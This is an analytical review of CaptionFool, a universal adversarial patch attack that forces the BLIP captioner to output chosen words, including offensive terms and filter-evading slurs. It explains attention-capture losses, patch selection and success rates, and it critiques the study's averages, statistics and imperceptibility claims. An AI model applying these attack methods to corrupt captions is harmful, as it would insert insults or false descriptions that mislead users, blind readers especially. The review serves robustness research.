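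Suppose vectors have two entries and a score is just the dot product. One token has the query (4, 1). The image has 577 tokens, and 576 of them have the key (−1, 0), which gives each a score of −4. The attacker controls the remaining key and moves it from (−1, 0) to (1.5, 0). If its score exceeds the others by z, its share of the attention is eᶻ / (eᶻ + 576).

| Attacked key | Lead over the other scores | Share of attention | Gain in share per unit of score |
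|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 8.7% | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0) | 6 | 41% | 0.24 |
| (1, 0) | 8 | 84% | 0.14 |
| (1.5, 0) | 10 | 97% | 0.02 |

At (1, 0), the attacked key receives 84% of this token's attention, while each of the other 576 keys receives about 0.03%. The same key receives 84% of the attention from a token with the query (4, −1) and 97% from one with the query (5, 0). It would receive almost none from a token with the query (−4, 0), so the attack depends on the queries being clustered.

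Adding squares lowers the required lead only slowly. One key needs a lead of ln 576, or about 6.4, to take half of the attention, while seven keys need only 4.4 each to do the same together. The extra squares also give the attacker seven times as many pixels to work with, which may matter more.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. The attacker could change one token and had to make it receive 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. A smaller change was enough when the vectors had more entries, when the query and key matrices had larger weights, and when the data lay further from zero, which separates the queries from the keys. Trained models tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the base vision transformer, the combined query and key matrices stretched a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

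#### Why an ordinary attack may miss this weakness

The last column of the table shows that, at the start, raising the attacked key's score by one unit would increase its share of attention by only about 0.002, so a gradient-based attack gets only a weak signal to raise it. Lovisotto and colleagues measured gradients in trained transformers and found that the part flowing through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part flowing through the values. An attack that uses only the classification loss therefore tends to change the content a square passes on while leaving the attention it receives largely unchanged.

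Patch-Fool's attention loss has the same problem, because it uses the weights after softmax. In Attention-Fool, Lovisotto and colleagues instead reward high scores before softmax, where each extra unit counts equally however small the current share of attention.

They compared the losses by altering a single square in the top left corner of each of 1,000 photographs. On a version of ViT-B that takes 384 by 384 pixel images, as BLIP does, the classification loss alone lowered robust accuracy to 13.2%. Adding a version of their own loss that draws the class token's attention lowered it to 1.9%. Patch-Fool's loss made the attack considerably weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 47.8%.

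This seems to contradict the three-point gain that Fu and colleagues found. Lovisotto and colleagues do not mention Patch-Fool's projection step, and if they left it out, their result is consistent with the poor performance of simply adding the losses. They also used a different optimiser and fixed the position of the square. Whatever the explanation, an attention loss like Patch-Fool's can easily weaken an attack.

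#### Evidence that attention causes the failure

An altered square could attract attention as a side effect while fooling the model in some other way. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on DETR, a transformer that locates objects. They placed a small patch in a corner of each photograph to make one version of the model miss objects elsewhere. The model's average precision, a measure of detection quality out of 100, fell from 54.3 to 7.3 when the attack used both the ordinary loss and their attention loss. When they replaced the single token they had targeted with its clean counterpart, precision rose to 52.9.

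For patches computed with the ordinary loss alone, the same replacement barely changed precision, from 17.7 to 17.5. The damage therefore did not depend on that one token. Two patches can look alike and both succeed while working differently inside the model.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Qin compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 trained in the same way. One adversarial square fooled the transformer on 61.5% of images and the convolutional network on 30.6%. Ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, fooled the transformer only 1.8% of the time even when it covered 32 squares, because little attention went from the other tokens to the corrupted squares.

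Gu and colleagues also attacked Mixer, a network that cuts the image into squares but has no attention. The attack succeeded on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet-50, so cutting the image into squares is probably not enough to explain the transformer's weakness. Flattening the transformer's attention weights, so that a single token could not dominate so easily, made the attack less successful.

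### Adversarial patches and attention sinks

Even without an attack, some tokens in vision transformers, called attention sinks, receive a large share of the attention. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), these tokens have unusually large activations, tend to lie on plain background near the edge of the image, and attract attention across very different photographs. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that each image has about two or three. When the researchers removed those tokens, others became sinks in a roughly fixed order.

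Several recent papers connect sinks with adversarial attacks. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, describe the altered square in both Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool as a sink token the attacker controls. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, suspect that attacks exploit the very large activations in big transformers, but they tested faint noise over the whole image, not patches.

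*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately creates attention sinks. It changes the image given to a multimodal language model, using one loss to make later tokens attend heavily to a chosen token and another to put more information about the whole input into that token. The model then describes things that are not in the picture. This is close to what CaptionFool attempts, except that the attacker in *Mirage in the Eyes* does not choose the false description.

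*DRIFT* (2026) measured attention capture in robot control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It placed an adversarial patch covering 3.5% of the image tokens in the camera image of a robot that was meant to pick up a bowl. That region received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" in the clean image and 28 to 33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt with the patch. This large shift comes from a single attempt, and most of the word's attention to the image still went elsewhere.

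A token can receive a lot of attention and still have little effect on the output. Natural sinks have value vectors close to zero, so they pass on very little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested what happens when a vision-language model loses a sink among its image tokens. In models where every layer uses full attention, the freed attention moved to a sink in the text and the answers barely changed.

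A sink can also mask the image content at its location. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified the few neurons that create sink tokens and used them to move the sinks onto misleading text in images. Masking the text this way improved the models' robustness to it by 43%.

An attacker who wants a particular caption therefore needs a token that both attracts attention and carries useful content. In the worked example, a captured token receives 84% of the attacked square's value. If that value is near zero, the model loses most of its information about the photograph but gains none about a balloon. Losing that information may be enough to make a classifier choose a wrong label, but not to make a captioner write the attacker's chosen word.

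Jayasundara and colleagues found that an attack can ruin a model's output without creating an attention sink. They used faint noise over the whole image to disrupt DETR's attention in four ways, including by spreading it evenly over all tokens. All four lowered average precision from 42.1 to below 3. Capturing attention is therefore only one way to make a model fail, but it is the most obvious way to get a chosen output because it lets the attacker supply the content.

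How well a patch captures attention also depends on the type of attention the model uses. Jayasundara and colleagues note that some newer object detectors use deformable attention, in which each token reads from only a few positions that it selects. No single key is then available to all the queries. BLIP's encoder uses global attention, which lacks this protection.

### How CaptionFool adapts the method

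Patch-Fool can choose a different square in every photograph. A universal attack needs one set of squares for all of them, so Parekh changed the selection as follows:

1. Run BLIP on the batch of clean photographs and collect the encoder's attention weights.
2. For each photograph, average the weights over all heads and all attending tokens, which gives one number per token.
3. List the top N tokens for that photograph, where N is the patch budget.
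4. Count how often each position appears in these lists, and put the N most frequent positions in the mask.

Averaging gives the same ranking as Patch-Fool's sum. Parekh lists the attention layer as 4, one earlier than Patch-Fool's default. If the code numbers layers from zero, as is common, layer 4 is the fifth layer.

Counting appearances discards information about how much attention each square receives. Suppose N is 3 and the batch has 15 photographs. A square that ranks fourth in all 15 never appears in a list, while one that ranks third in five photographs and near the bottom in the other ten appears five times. The mask may then include the second square but not the first, which is consistently important. Averaging the attention over the batch before ranking would avoid this.

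BLIP's encoder does not receive the target caption, so its attention to the clean photographs is the same for every target word. If Parekh used the same photographs throughout, all the target words shared one mask at each patch budget. The larger masks do not necessarily include all three squares from the smallest one, because a larger budget makes the lists longer and changes the counts.

Natural sinks complicate the selection further. They attract attention in many photographs and tend to lie near the edges, so they are likely to score well if they have already formed by the chosen layer. Such a position might be easy to turn into an adversarial sink, or it might be a poor choice because its token carries little information about the pixels there. Covering each square in turn and measuring how much the caption's probability changes would instead test influence directly.

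#### Combining the two gradients

During optimisation, CaptionFool computes the attention loss over the first six encoder layers, whereas Patch-Fool uses every layer. CaptionFool's loss does not directly reward the decoder's cross-attention to the altered patches, although Lovisotto and colleagues point out that an attention loss would extend easily to cross-attention.

Parekh takes a weighted average of the gradients of the attention loss and the language-modelling loss, with no projection step. In Patch-Fool's own test, using simple addition instead of projection raised DeiT-B's robust accuracy from 22% to 63%, so the omission could weaken the attack considerably. It could also be harmless, depending on how large the attention term is.

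Parekh gives a weight of 0.005 for the attention loss but no formula for the loss itself. If the loss sums over tokens and heads, as Patch-Fool's does, and BLIP has the base encoder, then each layer has 577 × 12 = 6,924 sets of attention weights. Over six layers, the weighted term could reach 6,924 × 6 × 0.005, or about 208, which could overwhelm the language-modelling loss. If the loss instead averages over tokens and heads, as the selection step does, the weighted term could never exceed 0.03 and would hardly affect the language-modelling loss.

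Patch-Fool maximises both terms of its objective, but CaptionFool has to lower the language-modelling loss while raising attention, so one gradient must be reversed before the two are combined. Parekh does not mention this reversal in the algorithm. If the code left it out, the attention term would push attention away from the altered squares.

#### What either part contributes

Parekh does not report how the attack performs with randomly chosen squares or without the attention loss, so the selection method and the loss might each help, do nothing or slightly weaken the attack. The high success rates show only that the whole combination works.

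Evidence from other attacks suggests that the choice of squares has a small effect on classifiers. Gu and colleagues attacked every position in turn on DeiT-tiny and had similar success at all of them. Lovisotto and colleagues moved their square from the corner to the centre, recomputed it there, and found little change for most of the transformers. However, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that attention-based placement consistently succeeded more often than random placement in ten simulated robot tasks.

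The choice of patches may matter more for CaptionFool than for Patch-Fool, because a perturbation that produces a chosen caption across images is harder to find than one that makes a classifier mislabel a single photograph. Any benefit from choosing patches carefully should be easiest to see with only three patches, when the attack is least able to compensate for badly placed ones.

The most relevant evidence on the attention loss comes from attacks that aim for a particular label. Lovisotto and colleagues tested such an attack with one square, and the classification loss alone succeeded on 23.8% of images for the 384-pixel ViT-B and 75.2% for DeiT-B. Adding their class-token attention loss changed these rates to 22.4% and 77.1%, without the large gains it had brought when any wrong label counted as success. They suggest that a targeted attack may need a different balance between the losses,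 because the classification loss cannot fall below zero when it is minimised but can grow without limit when it is maximised. CaptionFool also minimises its main loss, the language-modelling loss, and it uses the after-softmax type of attention loss, which performed worse in their tests. The language-modelling loss could therefore account for nearly all of CaptionFool's success.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents a later universal attack on robot models, with a more suitable attention loss. The loss is based on how much attention changes when the patch is added, so attention that a region already received in the clean image does not count. It also penalises increases in attention to other regions and requires the patch's increase to exceed the largest increase elsewhere by a set margin. CaptionFool starts with squares that already rank highly, and its loss counts the attention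 they received before the attack.

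## How success depends on the number of patches changed

Parekh ran the complete attack only on BLIP, with budgets of three, five and seven token patches, which cover 0.5%, 0.9% and 1.2% of the image. The 28 targets were 11 harmless words, 11 offensive words from a list of profanities, and 6 slurs that people use to evade filters for better-known terms. For each target and budget, Parekh applied the finished perturbation to 50 COCO photographs and reported the share on which the attack succeeded, but did not define success.

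| Harmless target word | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| balloon | 78% | 88% | 92% |
| pillow | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| mat | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| cake | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| embonpoint (plumpness) | 34% | 96% | 94% |
| eschew | 34% | 62% | 94% |
| dough | 24% | 80% | 86% |
| colonel | 22% | 74% | 94% |
| bulbs | 14% | 80% | 90% |
| wires | 10% | 86% | 94% |

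With three patches, the success rate depended heavily on the target word. The attack succeeded on 80% of photographs for "bottle" and 10% for "wires", and it never succeeded for four of the offensive targets, two of them slurs. With seven patches, the success rate was between 82% and 100% for all 28 targets, and at least 90% for 23 of them.

### Averages over the three groups

The averages that Parekh gives for each group do not always match the individual rates. The last column below recalculates them.

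| Group | Patches | Lowest and highest rate | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3 | 10–80% | 52% | 46% |
| Harmless | 5 | 62–96% | 84% | 83% |
| Harmless | 7 | 86–100% | 94% | 94% |
| Offensive | 3 | 0–76% | 61% | 45% |
| Offensive | 5 | 70–98% | 89% | 86% |
| Offensive | 7 | 82–100% | 96% | 93% |
| Slurs | 3 | 0–78% | 46% | 34% |
| Slurs | 5 | 42–100% | 78% | 76% |
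| Slurs | 7 | 86–98% | 95% | 95% |

The published figures overstate the three-patch attack's success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. Leaving out the targets that scored 0% does not reproduce the published figures, and the harmless group has no such targets. The errors are much smaller at seven patches, where the published success rate of 94 to 96% falls to 93 to 95% after correction. Both ranges describe group averages, so the success rate for a single target word could be noticeably higher or lower.

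Across all 28 targets, the average success rate was 43% with three patches, 83% with five and 94% with seven. Each extra pair of patches therefore removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. If that continued, nine patches would fail on about 2% of photographs, but Parekh did not test more than seven.

With seven patches changed, the offensive targets were about as easy to force as the harmless ones. A strong perturbation could evidently overcome any resistance to offensive words that BLIP learned in training.

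CaptionFool became fairly reliable with only slightly more area than Patch-Fool needed for the much easier task of making the classifier DeiT-B mislabel one photograph at a time. DeiT-B divides an image into 196 squares, each covering about the same share of the picture as three of BLIP's. In Patch-Fool, Fu and colleagues had to change two of DeiT-B's squares to fool it on nearly every photograph.

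### Number of squares and total area

BLIP's token patches are all the same size, so changing more of them always covers more of the picture, and Parekh's results cannot separate the two effects. A later paper, *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence on this. It assumes an attacker who sees only the text that a model returns, not its weights or probabilities.

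They divided each photograph into 49 squares, blanked out each in turn, and ranked the squares by how much this changed the meaning of the output. The attack then filled the highest-ranked square with noise and tried small random changes to it, keeping the directions that brought the output closer to the target. If this failed, the attack added the next square, up to four in total.

They measured how close in meaning the model's output was to the target, "Unknown", with 1 for a perfect match. When BLIP-2 captioned COCO photographs, the similarity was 0.44 without an attack. It rose to 0.64 with at most one square, 0.73 with two, 0.80 with three and 0.83 with four. As with CaptionFool, each additional square helped less than the one before. These scores do not measure the share of photographs on which the attack worked.

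Ai and colleagues also varied the size of the squares. Four squares from a 9 by 9 grid covered 4.9% of the photograph and reached 0.82, while two squares from the original 7 by 7 grid covered 4.1% and reached 0.73. Four squares from a 5 by 5 grid covered 16% but reached 0.84, barely more than the four small ones. In their attack, the number of squares therefore mattered more than the total area. The choice of squares also mattered, because four squares chosen at random reached 0.70, less than two well-chosen ones.

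Most of Ai and colleagues' experiments used a new pattern for each photograph. When they used the same squares and pattern for every photograph, the attack needed more queries and more squares, and matched the target less closely. They attribute this to the sensitive areas being in different places in different photographs. CaptionFool must handle the same variation, but it has the advantage of using BLIP's gradients.

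*CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found with older captioning models that a pasted patch, which can lie anywhere in the picture, also works better when it is larger.

### Which words needed more patches

With three patches changed, the harmless words fall into two groups. The attack succeeded on 62 to 80% of photographs for "bottle", "balloon", "pillow", "mat" and "cake", and on 10 to 34% for the other six words.

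Grammar may account for much of this gap. The five easier words are all singular nouns that fit after the final "a" of the template. Among the harder words, "wires" and "bulbs" are plural, "dough" normally takes no article, "embonpoint" needs "an", and "eschew" is a verb. Only "colonel" fits, and it is probably rare in captions of everyday scenes. A decoder that has just output "a" gives a plural noun or a verb a low probability, so the perturbation has to overcome this low probability as well as the content of the photograph. With seven patches it mostly did, and the two clusters averaged 97% and 92%.

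This explanation depends on whether the template ends in "a". Parekh's description of the loss includes the "a", but the published algorithm leaves it out. Without it, "a picture of wires" would be normal English but "a picture of balloon" would not. The published caption "a balloon with a heart on it" fits the template with the "a", but does not prove that every run used it.

Grammar does not explain why four targets had a success rate of 0% with three patches, since at least two of them are ordinary nouns that fit the template. The same targets succeeded on 42 to 88% of photographs with five patches and 82 to 98% with seven. This jump could mean that three patches were too few for these words, or that the optimisation got stuck. The optimisation starts from random values, and Parekh reports only one rate for each target and number of patches, so it is unclear whether a second run would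 also have failed.

COCO's training captions include "bottle" and probably "cake", although Parekh presents the harmless words as absent from them. *Deep Compositional Captioning* (2015) had to remove COCO's image-caption pairs that described bottles to test captioning of objects missing from the training captions. *Neural Baby Talk* (2018) includes both "bottle" and "cake" in its vocabulary for COCO's object categories. BLIP also learned from a large collection of noisy image-text pairs, where words like "balloon" and "pillow" are likely to occur. "Embonpoint" and "eschew" are better tests of whether the attack can produce unfamiliar content, and both reached 94% with seven patches.

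### How precisely 50 photographs measure a rate

A 94% success rate means the attack succeeded on 47 of the 50 photographs. With so few photographs, chance could move the result by several points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 87.4% to 100.6%, which includes impossible values above 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated results for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 test questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

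[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 47 successes in 50, this is (0.978 ± 0.076) / 1.077, or about 84 to 98%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chose the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results, after finding that it performed well on both simulated and real evaluations with small samples.

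The Wilson interval is especially useful for rates of 0% or 100%, where the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width. The 100% rate for "cake" with seven patches has a Wilson interval of 93 to 100%, and a 0% rate has an interval of 0 to 7%.

At three patches, the differences between words are far too large to come from the choice of photographs alone. The interval is 67 to 89% for "bottle" and 4 to 21% for "wires". The standard deviation of the 28 rates is 28 points, whereas sampling 50 photographs would produce at most about 7. At seven patches, the standard deviation is only 5 points, compared with about 3 from sampling, so most of the ranking of words may be due to chance.

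Success rates were slightly lower with seven patches than with five for three targets. "Embonpoint" fell from 96% to 94%, and two offensive targets fell by 2 and 4 points. Each drop amounts to only one or two photographs, which is well within the noise. A small real drop is also possible, because the seven-patch mask might not include every square in the five-patch mask.

The success rate remains uncertain even when the results for all targets are pooled. At seven patches, the attack succeeded in 1,319 of 1,400 tests, which would give an interval of about 93 to 95% if the tests were independent. But Parekh used the same 50 photographs for every target, and many different perturbations may fail on a photograph with a very prominent subject. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. They found that with little data, neither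 the ordinary formula nor a standard correction for such clusters gave reliable intervals. Parekh gives no results for individual photographs, so readers cannot tell whether the same few account for most of the failures.

These intervals also exclude the variation between repeated runs of the optimisation. Measuring this variation would require computing several perturbations for each target from different random starting values.

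Parekh also does not report how often the target words appear without an attack, or with random noise in the same squares. For most of the targets, the rate is probably close to zero. When Zhang and colleagues pasted random noise onto photographs, none of their three captioning models produced the chosen sentence. But a few COCO photographs may well show a cake or a bottle, so those two words could appear without an attack.

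### Scattering the change over the image

Parekh also tested a sparse version of the attack, which can change individual pixels anywhere in the image. It adapts a variant of Patch-Fool in which every pixel has a score. At each step, the attack changes only the pixels with the highest scores, up to a set number. The optimiser updates the scores of all pixels, including unselected ones, so the selection can change between steps.

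Parekh tried this on six of the 28 targets: "balloon", "cake", two offensive words and two slurs. The table compares it with the patch attack on the same six targets.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Share of image | "balloon" | "cake" | Average of six targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 patches | 768 | 0.5% | 78% | 62% | 62% |
| 5 patches | 1,280 | 0.9% | 88% | 92% | 84% |
| 7 patches | 1,792 | 1.2% | 92% | 100% | 94% |
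| Sparse | 30,000 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 62% |
| Sparse | 40,000 | 27% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| Sparse | 50,000 | 34% | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The averages match almost exactly, but the sparse attack changed 28 to 39 times as many pixels to reach them. It was also optimised for 200 steps instead of 150, with a larger batch of photographs. Fu and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested Patch-Fool on the classifier DeiT-S. With about 250 pixels changed, the attack was weakest when they were all in one square and strongest when they were spread over 16 squares.

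The comparison does not isolate the effect of scattering, because Parekh did not test the sparse attack with as few pixels as the patch attack. It also does not show how well an intermediate attack would work, such as one that changes half the pixels in 14 squares.

Parekh puts the minimum for reliable performance at roughly 20% of the image. At that level, the attack's success rate averaged only 62%, and it was 6% for one offensive target. The rate for that target rose to 48% with 40,000 pixels and 84% with 50,000. For an attacker who needs most words to work on most photographs, the practical minimum is therefore closer to a quarter or a third of the image.

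### Whether people would notice the changes

The study's aim was an imperceptible change. A post on Parekh's blog, *One Patch to Rule Them All*, goes further and describes the original and attacked images as looking "identical to humans". Neither the study nor the post reports a test with human viewers.

The claim is doubtful because a small altered area can still be easy to see. Each of BLIP's squares is one twenty-fourth of the image's width, so it would be half a centimetre across in a photograph 12 centimetres wide. Fu and colleagues describe Patch-Fool's altered squares as noisy patches that resemble damage from a faulty camera sensor, and observe that changing more of them makes the attack easier to see. CaptionFool does not state its limit on the changes, but the limit is probably loose because the optimisation steps are large.

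One of the published captions from the seven-patch attack is a slur followed by "with a green dot", which may refer to an altered square.

Averaging the change over the whole image can hide how visible an attack is. If an attack shifts every pixel in seven squares by 128 out of 255 brightness levels, the average shift over the image is less than 2 levels. Faint noise that shifts every pixel by 8 levels has an average shift more than four times as large, yet the seven squares would be much easier to spot.

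Work on sparse attacks against image classifiers identified this weakness early. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) point out that such attacks usually change each altered pixel a great deal, which can make them detectable. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) likewise warns that limiting only the number of altered pixels can leave those pixels very different in colour from their surroundings. Croce and Hein therefore changed pixels only where the image already varies a lot, such as in textured areas, and avoided horizontal and vertical edges. CaptionFool cannot choose places this way because its squares stay in the same positions for every photograph, so a square that covers leaves in one may cover clear sky in another.

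Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their patches can be noticeable up close, but argue that noise over the whole image is more intrusive when it has to be strong enough to work equally well. This is a reasonable argument for preferring patches to strong noise. It also counts against CaptionFool's sparse version, because strong changes to at least a fifth of all pixels would probably look like heavy static over the whole photograph. Parekh expects scattered changes to look more natural, and Fu and colleagues did find them less noticeable, but in examples that changed only 250 pixels, about 0.5% of the image.

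The blog post's claim that the attack does not fool people is better supported. Changing seven patches leaves almost 99% of the picture untouched, so a viewer would still recognise a dog. A person who compared the caption with the photograph would notice that they did not match, even without noticing the altered patches.

An attacker could make the squares less visible by capping how much each colour value changes. Fu and colleagues tested such caps on the classifier DeiT-S with four altered squares. The classifier was still correct on 28% of photographs with a cap of 8 levels out of 255, on 7% with a cap of 16, and on 0.6% with a cap of 32. Forcing a chosen word with one pattern for all photographs, as CaptionFool does, is harder, and Parekh does not report how its success rate changes as the cap tightens.

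## What counts as a forced caption

Parekh does not define success, so it is unclear what the success rates in CaptionFool's tables measure. A photograph may have counted as a success only if BLIP returned the full target caption, or whenever the target word appeared in the output. The same captions can give very different rates under the two rules.

### Four criteria

An attack can succeed in four senses: the caption changes in any way, contains the target word, comes close to the target in meaning, or matches the target sentence. The table applies these criteria to invented captions for eight photographs. The target caption is "a picture of a balloon", but the captioner removes the prompt "a picture of" from its output, so an exact match reads "a balloon".

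| Caption without attack | Caption with attack | Changed | Target word | Close in meaning | Target sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog on the grass | a dog on a lawn | yes | no | no | no |
| a train at a station | a train with a green light | yes | no | no | no |
| a man on a horse | a man on a horse with a balloon | yes | yes | no | no |
| a plate of food | a plate of food and a balloon | yes | yes | no | no |
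| a cat on a bed | a big inflatable toy in the air | yes | no | yes | no |
| a bus on a street | a red balloon in the sky | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a boat on a lake | a balloon | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a child with a balloon | a child with a balloon | no | yes | no | no |
| Success rate | | 88% | 63% | 38% | 13% |

A caption can pass a stricter criterion and fail a looser one. The caption that mentions an inflatable toy is close in meaning to "balloon", but it fails the word test because it doesn't contain that word. The caption for the child's photograph passes the word test even though the attack had no effect on it.

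Each criterion requires further choices. A word search that ignores word boundaries also matches inside longer words, such as "mat" in "tomatoes" and "cake" in "pancakes". A test of meaning needs a similarity score and a threshold. A sentence test may require the caption to equal the target or only to contain it. With the prompt included, "a picture of a balloon with a heart on it" contains the whole target sentence but does not equal it.

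The criterion that matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to insert an insult into a photograph's description only needs the caption to contain that word, while one who wants a blind reader to believe in an event that never happened needs to control the caption's meaning. If the goal is to make captions unreliable, almost any change is enough.

### How far the criteria diverge in practice

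In attacks on older captioning models, the success rate already depended heavily on what counted as a match. In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021), 32% to 67% of captions matched the target exactly, and the share rose with the strength of the noise. Almost 94% of the failed captions still contained at least one keyword from the target. If that share held for the weakest noise, the success rate would be 32% when counting only exact matches and about 96% when counting any caption with at least one keyword.

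*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) calls exact match too conservative because it can reject a caption with the right meaning. Its tests on the DenseCap captioner also used METEOR, a score from 0 to 1 that gives credit for shared words, word stems and synonyms. An attack counted as successful if at least one of the model's five highest-ranked captions scored above 0.15 against the target, and more than 97% of attacks met this threshold.

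A METEOR threshold of 0.15 is low. Chen and colleagues compared a captioner's descriptions of photographs before and after a strong attack, and the two sets scored 0.11 against each other even though the attack had largely replaced the captions' content.

The problem persists with general-purpose models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) presents an attack that used faint noise to make models describe a different, target image. The evaluation assigned each target image several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and scored GPT-4o's descriptions of 100 attacked photographs in four ways.

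| Criterion | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| A language model rates the similarity to the target description above 0.3 | 95% |
| At least one keyword matches | 82% |
| More than half of the keywords match | 54% |
| All keywords match | 13% |

The success rate of over 90% in the title is based on the loosest of these measures. Even the strictest does not require the model to produce the target sentence.

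Later evaluations have kept the graded approach. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports separate success rates for matching one keyword, most of them or all of them, and accepts synonyms. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) normally counts an attack as successful when a language model rates the similarity above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, its attack succeeded on an average of 20% of images across four models, and two rival attacks on 14%.

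Similarity scores also need a baseline, because unrelated texts rarely score zero. Ai and colleagues measured 0.44 for BLIP-2 on unaltered photographs, and three other models scored between 0.45 and 0.51.

### What CaptionFool probably counted

Judging by the tables, an attack probably didn't count as successful just because the caption changed. With three patches changed, the success rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the target word. If any change to the caption had counted, the rates should have been much more alike, because the attack made changes of similar size to the same 50 photographs each time.

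Exact match is also unlikely to be the criterion. Parekh's sample captions include "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle" and "a balloon with a heart on it", and neither equals its target with or without the prompt. In three other samples, the target is a slur or other offensive word and the caption continues with "with a green dot", "in a bottle" or "bear", so these aren't exact matches either. Several words reached rates of 98 or 100% with seven patches. If those were exact-match rates, BLIP would have had to stop right after the target word almost every time.

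All five samples contain the target word, which Parekh prints in bold, so a caption most likely counted as forced if the word appeared anywhere in it. Parekh may have tested for meaning instead, but describes no similarity score or judge, and a verb such as "eschew" would be hard to score that way.

On this reading, a rate of 94 to 96% measures how often the attack inserted a word. The motorcycle caption shows that an attack can do this without controlling the rest of the caption. If the motorcycle is in the photograph, as seems likely, a blind reader would still learn about it from this caption, whereas the target caption, "a picture of a bottle", would have left it out.

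The balloon caption is closer to the target, adding only a heart. Counting words has another limit. In the caption ending in "bear", the slur reads as part of an animal's name, so the attacker got the word without clearly getting the intended meaning.

These samples look more like forced insertion of a word than control of the whole caption, but they can't show how often captions still describe the original scene, because Parekh selected them and they come from attacks of different strengths. The motorcycle caption comes from the three-patch attack, and a seven-patch attack may replace the main subject more often. Publishing all the captions would settle this, as would reporting, for each target, the share of exact matches and the share of captions that still name the photograph's real subject.

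### How arbitrary the target captions were

Parekh's experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's statement that the attack can produce "arbitrary target captions". All 28 targets are short terms, 26 of them single words, and each completes the phrase "a picture of a". Parekh did not test long sentences, or captions that give a number of objects or a relation between them, such as "three balloons above a train".

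Longer targets are likely to be harder because the attack must force several improbable words. If it could put any one content word into 94% of captions, and success with each word were independent, all four words of a four-word target would appear in 78% of captions (0.94⁴). Real words are not independent. Once a decoder has generated "balloon", it may readily continue with "sky", but one wrong word early on can also change the rest of the caption.

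Forcing a caption to state a particular relation between objects requires a stronger attack and a different test of success. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" contain the same words, so you can't determine whether the attacker obtained the intended sentence by counting words.

The failures Chen and colleagues report suggest that control over the caption tends to break down gradually, even with new noise for each photograph. When they targeted three keywords and gave the attack its highest weight, every failed caption still contained at least one keyword, and the average was 1.6. A universal patch for a long sentence might fail in the same way, with the model generating a different sentence that contains some of the target words.

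Parekh also asserts that some of the offensive outputs would pass word filters, but did not run any captions through a filter.

### The COCO words and the missing controls

Parekh uses the 11 harmless targets to test whether the attack can produce content outside COCO's training captions, but "bottle" and probably "cake" appear in those captions. A COCO page on Hugging Face shows the caption "a woman cutting a large white sheet cake" in a part of the collection that developers commonly add to the training data for captioning models.

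Leaving out both words lowers the harmless group's average from 46% to 40% with three patches and from 94% to 93% with seven, so the error weakens Parekh's description of the test more than the test's result.

Some of the other nine words may also appear in COCO, since even unusual words turn up in a collection this large. *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects* (2016) reports 5 mentions of "bonsai", 30 of "teapot" and 144 of "scarf" in its training captions. Only a search of the full text could show that a word is absent.

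Absence from COCO would also be a poor measure of what is new to BLIP, because BLIP was also trained on many other captions. In the 2016 tests, a captioner trained only on COCO's image-caption pairs used rare words such as these in 2.9% of its sentences about pictures of the objects they name. A version also trained on outside images and text used them in 35%.

#### How often the words appear without an attack

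The clean-image rates that Parekh leaves out matter most for "bottle" and "cake". If a word appears in a share c of captions without the attack and a share a with it, and the attack never removes the word, then the attack added the word to

(a − c) / (1 − c)

of the photographs whose captions lacked it.

*Captioning Images with Diverse Objects* gives a rough upper limit for c. About 10% of COCO's training data consisted of images and captions about eight objects, including bottles, so bottles alone account for less. Captioning models may also omit bottles that people mention. In *Deep Compositional Captioning*, a model trained on all the COCO image-caption pairs scored 23% for its use of "bottle", compared with 91% for "zebra", on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken mentions. BLIP is a stronger captioner and may do better.

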